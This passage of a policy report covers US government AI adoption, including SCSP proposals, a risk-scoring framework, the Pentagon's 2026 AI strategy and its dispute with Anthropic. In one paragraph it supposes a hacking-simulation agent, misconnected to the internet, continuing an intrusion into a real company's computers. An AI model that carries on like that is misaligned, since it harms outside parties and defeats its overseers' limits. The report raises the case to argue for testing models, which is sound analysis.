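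The wartime finding is weak. It rests on eight infantry officers and two artillery officers, and SCSP calls the study's results "directional rather than definitive." SCSP's example of AI identifying objects at a high level of complexity is also a poor match for combat. The example is working out how a virus reacts to a new drug, while an officer in combat may have to recognize a camouflaged vehicle through smoke as an enemy tries to deceive the sensors. Steckler recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

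The percentages also don't measure how much time AI would save, since an activity counts in full even if AI helps with only part of it. But SCSP left out agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction, so the study may understate what current systems can do.

SCSP wants the Army to use commercial AI for jobs that resemble civilian ones and save custom development for combat. It also wants AI to take over paperwork from company commanders, who routinely work more than 12 hours a day, according to a RAND study that SCSP cites. SCSP argues that the time saved should go into training, because headquarters might otherwise fill it with new requests for information.

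The Army had begun to act before the study came out. It created an AI career field for officers and in June 2025 commissioned several technology executives from companies such as Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

The government-wide US Tech Force resembles the rotations SCSP proposed, though it mainly brings people into government and SCSP wanted exchanges in both directions. Engineers and data scientists join agencies for two years, with training from technology companies and managers drawn from industry, according to *What They're Saying* (2025), a release from the Office of Personnel Management. Brookings considers such programs useful but wants permanent career paths too, because knowledge leaves with each group of participants. It also warns of conflicts of interest when people move directly between companies and agencies.

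Trump's Memorandum 11 ordered work to begin on a reserve of outside AI experts that national security agencies could call on. The NSCAI had proposed a civilian digital reserve in 2021. The memorandum also calls for a training curriculum for national security staff but does not require AI in wargames. Neither the reserve nor Tech Force substitutes for the academy, which would train people from the start of their careers.

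### Institutions

An agency can have money and skilled people and still persist with a bad project. Steckler writes that the Army first paired drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq in 2006. A commander told him that this had raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the aging Shadow drone, mostly to serve as extra lookouts for the helicopter pilots. Units began to deploy without their Shadows, but the Army kept the program until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that rewards officers for reporting success and gives junior leaders few ways to say that something isn't working.

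SCSP's defense memo cites a count of more than 200 innovation teams across the Pentagon, none with the power to buy new technology at scale for all the services. SCSP would create a Joint Warfighting and Innovation Command to design future forces, run field experiments and manage a "colorless" budget, meaning money that Congress has not tied to one category such as research or procurement. A senior civilian would merge the innovation offices that report to the secretary of defense. The command might end duplication, but it would do little for a company commander who knows that a particular drone is useless. Groen's proposals for frontline units come closer to addressing that problem.

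In January 2026 the Pentagon made its under secretary for research and engineering its single chief technology officer and brought its main innovation offices into one system, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). SCSP had suggested an expanded version of the under secretary's post as one of three places to put the merged offices. The Pentagon has adopted roughly the civilian half of SCSP's design, in the research arm where Groen thinks AI does not belong.

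For the government as a whole, SCSP's AGI memo calls for several "moonshot" programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project. SCSP argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country can try different approaches in parallel to improve the chances that one will work. A steering committee would set up the programs within six months and report directly to the president. It would be modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, through which leading scientists organized work on radar and the atomic bomb. A small team under the vice president would then work full-time on longer-term competition in AI, energy, networks and computing.

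SCSP says the moonshots should be "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications," which could mean either building AGI or buying it from the companies that build it. The government might well be able to afford several programs if it only bought and adapted those companies' systems. But if each program tried to build AGI, they would compete with one another for chips and researchers, and with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers.

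The governance memo also proposes a national chief data officer in the White House, who would set common data standards so that agencies can exchange records, and oversee a shared hub where researchers and small businesses can find government datasets. The military, at least, needs this kind of help. Steckler quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape," scattered and unlabeled.

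The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to a moonshot so far. The Department of Energy runs it and uses the national laboratories' computers and data to speed up scientific research with AI. Memorandum 11 also gives it a role in national security. It has the scale and central direction SCSP asked for, but its purpose is scientific discovery, and SCSP wanted several programs. Memorandum 11 does not create the team under the vice president or the national chief data officer.

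### Influence or resemblance?

SCSP sent recommendations to the White House while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. When the plan came out, SCSP (2025) said that the plan's main pillars "align broadly" with its own vision, and Bajraktari wrote that the plan "aligns closely" with its recommendations. Neither statement identifies a passage that officials took from SCSP, and many other organizations also wanted faster permits, more AI in government and better training.

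SCSP's most distinctive proposals are a better test of its influence, because officials would be less likely to arrive at them on their own. These include the 1 percent innovation budget, the new joint command, the AGI cluster and the infrastructure bank, none of which appears in Memorandum 11. The NSCAI's influence was much easier to see, because Congress wrote several of its proposals into law within a year.

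SCSP has access to government officials. SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026) lists an interview with Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge of the Genesis Mission, but the interview took place after the program had begun.

SCSP also opposes the administration at times. In July 2026 OMB was considering a rule under which political appointees would review every discretionary research grant and agencies could cancel grants when their priorities changed. SCSP's *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026) warned that the rule would unsettle long-term research and drive away private partners. It asked OMB to keep expert judgment of scientific merit as the main basis for awards, and to make officials explain in writing whenever they overruled that judgment.

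## Can the government adopt AI quickly and safely at the same time?

SCSP thinks the government can, if regulators leave most uses of AI alone and concentrate on the few that could do great harm or great good. In its January 2025 governance memo, SCSP called for a "minimalist regulatory approach" that reserves regulators' resources for "highly consequential" uses. It pointed to a method for finding those uses that it had published in November 2023 with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research center that works mainly for the US government.

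### Finding the highly consequential uses

Under SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023), a regulator first does a quick screening to see whether an AI use could foreseeably affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or bring very large benefits. If not, the regulator stops there. Otherwise, the regulator scores both the harms and the benefits, decides whether the use is highly consequential, and checks again from time to time, because the system or the way people use it may change. SCSP also recommends a register of assessments that the public can comment on.

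Most of the work is in the scoring. SCSP lists ten categories of harm, such as "liberty loss" and "opportunity loss," and pairs each with a category of benefit. Within the categories the regulator names specific harms and gives each one eight scores, for example from 1 to 5. Four scores cover severity: how acute the harm is, how widely it spreads, how unevenly it falls and how long it lasts. The other four cover likelihood: how probable the harm is, how often it would occur, how hard it is to catch in time and how hard it is for people to opt out. The regulator then calculates:

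harm magnitude = (sum of severity scores ÷ 20) × (sum of likelihood scores ÷ 20)

The divisor of 20 is the highest possible sum of the scores. Benefits have four impact scores but only two likelihood scores, so their likelihood sum is divided by 10. Averaging the magnitudes in a category is one way to get a figure for the whole category.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool that flags claims as probably fraudulent, and the agency stops payment on them until an official has checked. SCSP's categories apply to such a tool, though the scores here are invented. A false accusation might score 4 for acuteness because the claimant loses income, 2 for spread because the tool flags few people, and 4 each for unevenness and duration, for a total of 14. Its likelihood scores might be 4, 3, 4 and 5, the last because claimants cannot opt out.

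| Effect | Category | Severity or impact | Likelihood | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | Liberty loss | 14/20 | 16/20 | 0.56 |
| No effective way to contest a decision | Liberty loss | 12/20 | 14/20 | 0.42 |
| Discrimination in benefits | Opportunity loss | 14/20 | 15/20 | 0.525 |
| Fraud detection | Privacy protection | 12/20 | 8/10 | 0.48 |
| Higher productivity | Operational improvement | 14/20 | 9/10 | 0.63 |

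Liberty loss averages 0.49 and opportunity loss is 0.525, so the harm categories total 1.015. The benefit categories total 1.11. Whether the tool is highly consequential depends on which test the regulator picks, and SCSP suggests several without setting thresholds. If the regulator asks whether any harm category exceeds 0.5, the tool qualifies because of opportunity loss, but no harm category exceeds a threshold of 0.6. If the regulator compares totals, the benefits are slightly larger. SCSP leaves the choice open because sectors tolerate different risks, but two careful regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

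Averaging also gives a regulator who lists minor harms a lower score than one who leaves them out. Adding a trivial liberty harm that scores 1 on every factor, for a magnitude of 0.04, lowers the category average from 0.49 to 0.34, although the tool is no safer than before. SCSP allows weighted averages, which would help, and accepts that one serious harm can be enough. It also warns that a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, yet the formula adds and multiplies the scores as if it were. The framework is probably more useful as a checklist that makes regulators write down their reasons than as a calculation.

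SCSP also wrote the framework for regulators who oversee a sector, which leaves a gap when the government adopts AI itself. A benefits agency that runs the fraud tool may have no outside regulator, and would then be assessing its own project. The framework also doesn't cover what to do about a highly consequential use. In this case, a fairly obvious safeguard is that the agency could keep paying claimants until an official has confirmed the fraud. That would spare wrongly flagged claimants most of the harm, though some payments would go to real fraudsters.

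### Systems that act on their own

Some military systems will act without an official checking each decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who advises SCSP, proposed how the Pentagon should test them in a September 2025 paper, *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*. Like Groen's, it carries a notice that the views are Shanahan's alone.

Shanahan wants the Pentagon to build autonomous systems faster, but to keep examining each one from before development until it is retired. A Pentagon directive already requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. He would use those reviews to define the conditions in which each system may operate. Independent teams would attack each system as an enemy might, and commanders would have to know whether they could recall or disable a weapon after launch.

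Shanahan's firmest rule is "no first use in combat." Troops would first try an advanced system in training, exercises and wargames, which would test both the troops and the system. He also lists "field to learn" among his six priorities, which is compatible with the first-use rule only if much of the learning happens in exercises. He doesn't estimate how long this would take, though a secretary of defense trying to move quickly would need to know.

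In a newsletter about agentic AI more generally, which NewsUSA's *The Battle to Govern Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes, Bajraktari argues that governing an agent means governing the "scaffolding" around its model more than the model itself. The scaffolding is the software that connects the model to email or payment systems, stores its memory, breaks its goals into tasks and restricts what it may do, so spending limits and human sign-offs belong there.

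SCSP sees three gaps in current practice. Nobody can reliably trace who authorized an agent's action. Existing frameworks check whether an agent finished its task, but not whether it did so safely. Agents also build profiles of their users that may be more sensitive than the users would like. SCSP still thinks institutions should neither fear agentic AI nor put it off.

But scaffolding can fail. Suppose a security team tells an agent to break into computers in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected the agent to the internet. The agent finds signs that one of the computers belongs to a real company. It could stop and report this, or carry on with its task.

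Better scaffolding would prevent a break-in here, because the agent could not reach anything outside without the connection. But people make configuration mistakes, so it also matters whether the model stops when it finds evidence that something is wrong. An agency therefore has good reason to test the model as well as its permissions, and to test again when the supplier changes the model.

### The Pentagon puts speed first

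Four months after Shanahan's paper, Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a different emphasis. It is based on seven "pace-setting projects," which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technologists. Agent Network applies AI agents to battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying it out, and Ender's Foundry develops simulations. Two intelligence projects aim to turn technical intelligence into new capabilities faster and to make deterrence more flexible. The last two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, give ordinary staff access to models and agents.

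Project leaders must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, starting in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Hegseth also gave every service, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the seven. A separate "model parity" rule is meant to bring new commercial models into the Pentagon within 30 days of their release. The American lead over the best open Chinese models is only three or four months, so meeting that deadline would preserve most of it.

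To make such deadlines possible, a "barrier removal board" meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not set by law. The strategy covers security authorizations, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for military program managers, notes that the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which the board cannot waive, set binding provisions just as Hegseth was demanding wartime speed.

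The University of Oxford (2026), in an expert comment, quotes the strategy's judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means, roughly, that a system does what people intend. The judgment is defensible for office software, because a staff officer can throw away a bad summary from GenAI.mil, while a month's delay deprives a large workforce of a month's use. It is much harder to defend for a drone swarm, where an error could kill people before anyone notices. Shanahan separates decision aids from weapons for this reason, but Hegseth does not make that distinction in the quoted sentence.

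Many security professionals seem less comfortable with the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey whose respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That majority includes people who find the risk barely acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, supported the work.

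The Foreign Policy Research Institute broadly approves of the strategy but wants what it calls "safe speed." Every waiver would come with continuous evaluation and records that auditors can follow. The Pentagon would measure how quickly it can remove a failing system as well as how quickly it can install a new one. This is sensible advice for software, but removing a faulty targeting system will not undo a strike. The institute also worries that forced data sharing will give hackers and spies more to steal, and that model parity will leave the Pentagon dependent on a few suppliers.

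### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon already depended heavily on Anthropic. Until early 2026 the company provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and defense staff liked its ease of use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Hegseth's January strategy then required all contracts to include a clause permitting "any lawful use" within 180 days.

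Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, as Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed to have secured every safety term Anthropic had sought, and more.

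The formal designation followed in early March. It bars the Pentagon from using Claude, and contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth told Congress that the designation was necessary to protect national security, while Anthropic described it as punishment in a contract dispute, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had never applied the label to an American company before, and the two laws it relied on were meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, as Quartz (2026) explains. Leaders from national security, business and technology objected in a letter to Congress (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026).

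The Pentagon and the company each have a reasonable principle. A supplier that can veto lawful missions has a say in military policy that no voter gave it, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when ordered to use it. But "lawful" is a weak safeguard where few laws address the technology, and a company that knows how its model fails has good reason to keep it out of weapons that fire without human approval. The Pentagon's principle would justify finding another supplier, but it is a poor justification for blacklisting this one. The Oxford comment notes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened it to competition.

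Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by a vote of two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in continuing to integrate Claude into its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

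SCSP does not appear to have taken a public position on the dispute, but the outcome is awkward for anyone who wants fast adoption. Hegseth's strategy was supposed to get the best models to the troops within 30 days, and the fight over its contract terms ended with a ban on a model the troops were already using.

### Where speed and safety conflict

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) agrees with SCSP that the government is adopting AI too slowly, but her reasons have little to do with China. Writing for Forethought, a research organization concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI, she argues that officials who cannot use AI will struggle to oversee companies that can, or to respond to crises that AI causes. She adds that an agency that puts off AI for years may have to install it in a rush after a crisis, when the systems are more powerful, its staff know little about them and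 a few suppliers can dictate terms.

She also warns that agencies adopting AI in haste may accept unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency, and that whoever controls those systems may gain hidden influence over government decisions. She forecasts the late rush but doesn't estimate its probability. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, which sets 30-day deadlines after years of slow progress, looks like a mild example, though no sudden crisis prompted it.

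Vaintrob thinks it is a mistake to be simply for or against speed, since nobody can control adoption across the whole government. She looks for measures that make adoption both faster and safer. Technical staff can install a good system and recognize a bad one. If one agency can rely on another's security approval, it saves months and can put the effort into checks specific to its own use. Well-kept data makes AI easier to adopt and to test, and clear rules encourage cautious officials to use it. SCSP's proposals on talent, data standards and advance approval of updates are mostly of this kind. Vaintrob adds that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most, so she favors a few strong ones, automated where possible.

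Public opinion is another reason to test AI thoroughly. SCSP and Gallup surveyed 3,152 US adults online in June 2026 and published the results that September. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 percent call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent in 2025, but trust "remains low and largely unchanged." Optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs has fallen. In the 2025 survey, majorities favored government regulation and independent expert testing, and Gallup described trust as closely tied to adoption. Neither survey shows that testing would raise trust, but greater familiarity evidently hasn't raised it, so SCSP cannot count on wider use to win people over.

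Speed and safety conflict when testing takes time and mistakes can't be undone. An agency can give a chatbot to 50 employees and withdraw it if it causes problems. But faster procurement cannot shorten the exercises that Shanahan wants before an autonomous weapon is used in war, and if China fields a similar weapon sooner, the delay puts the United States at a military disadvantage.

Speed and safety conflict most over AGI. In January 2025 SCSP called for AGI "moonshots" modeled on the Manhattan Project. Two months later its chairman, Eric Schmidt, argued against something close to that proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote for himself, not SCSP, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They warned that a state-led race of this kind could provoke rivals. A country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond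 human ability at nearly all intellectual work, might be able to dominate every other country. Its rivals would foresee this and might sabotage the project first, by hacking it or even bombing its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter any country from a dash for superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

They also suggest building large AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. SCSP, however, wanted to put its AGI cluster on a military base in the Washington area.

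The two positions overlap more than this suggests. SCSP may have meant that the government should buy AGI from companies, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also favors carefully bringing AI into the armed forces. Deterrence also works only if each country can tell how close the other is, and a decisive advance might be an algorithm that no satellite can see. But if Schmidt and his co-authors are even partly right, a declared national race to AGI carries a danger that better testing at home cannot remove, because it depends on what Beijing fears. Routine government uses of AI, such as a chatbot in a benefits office, give Beijing no comparable reason for fear.
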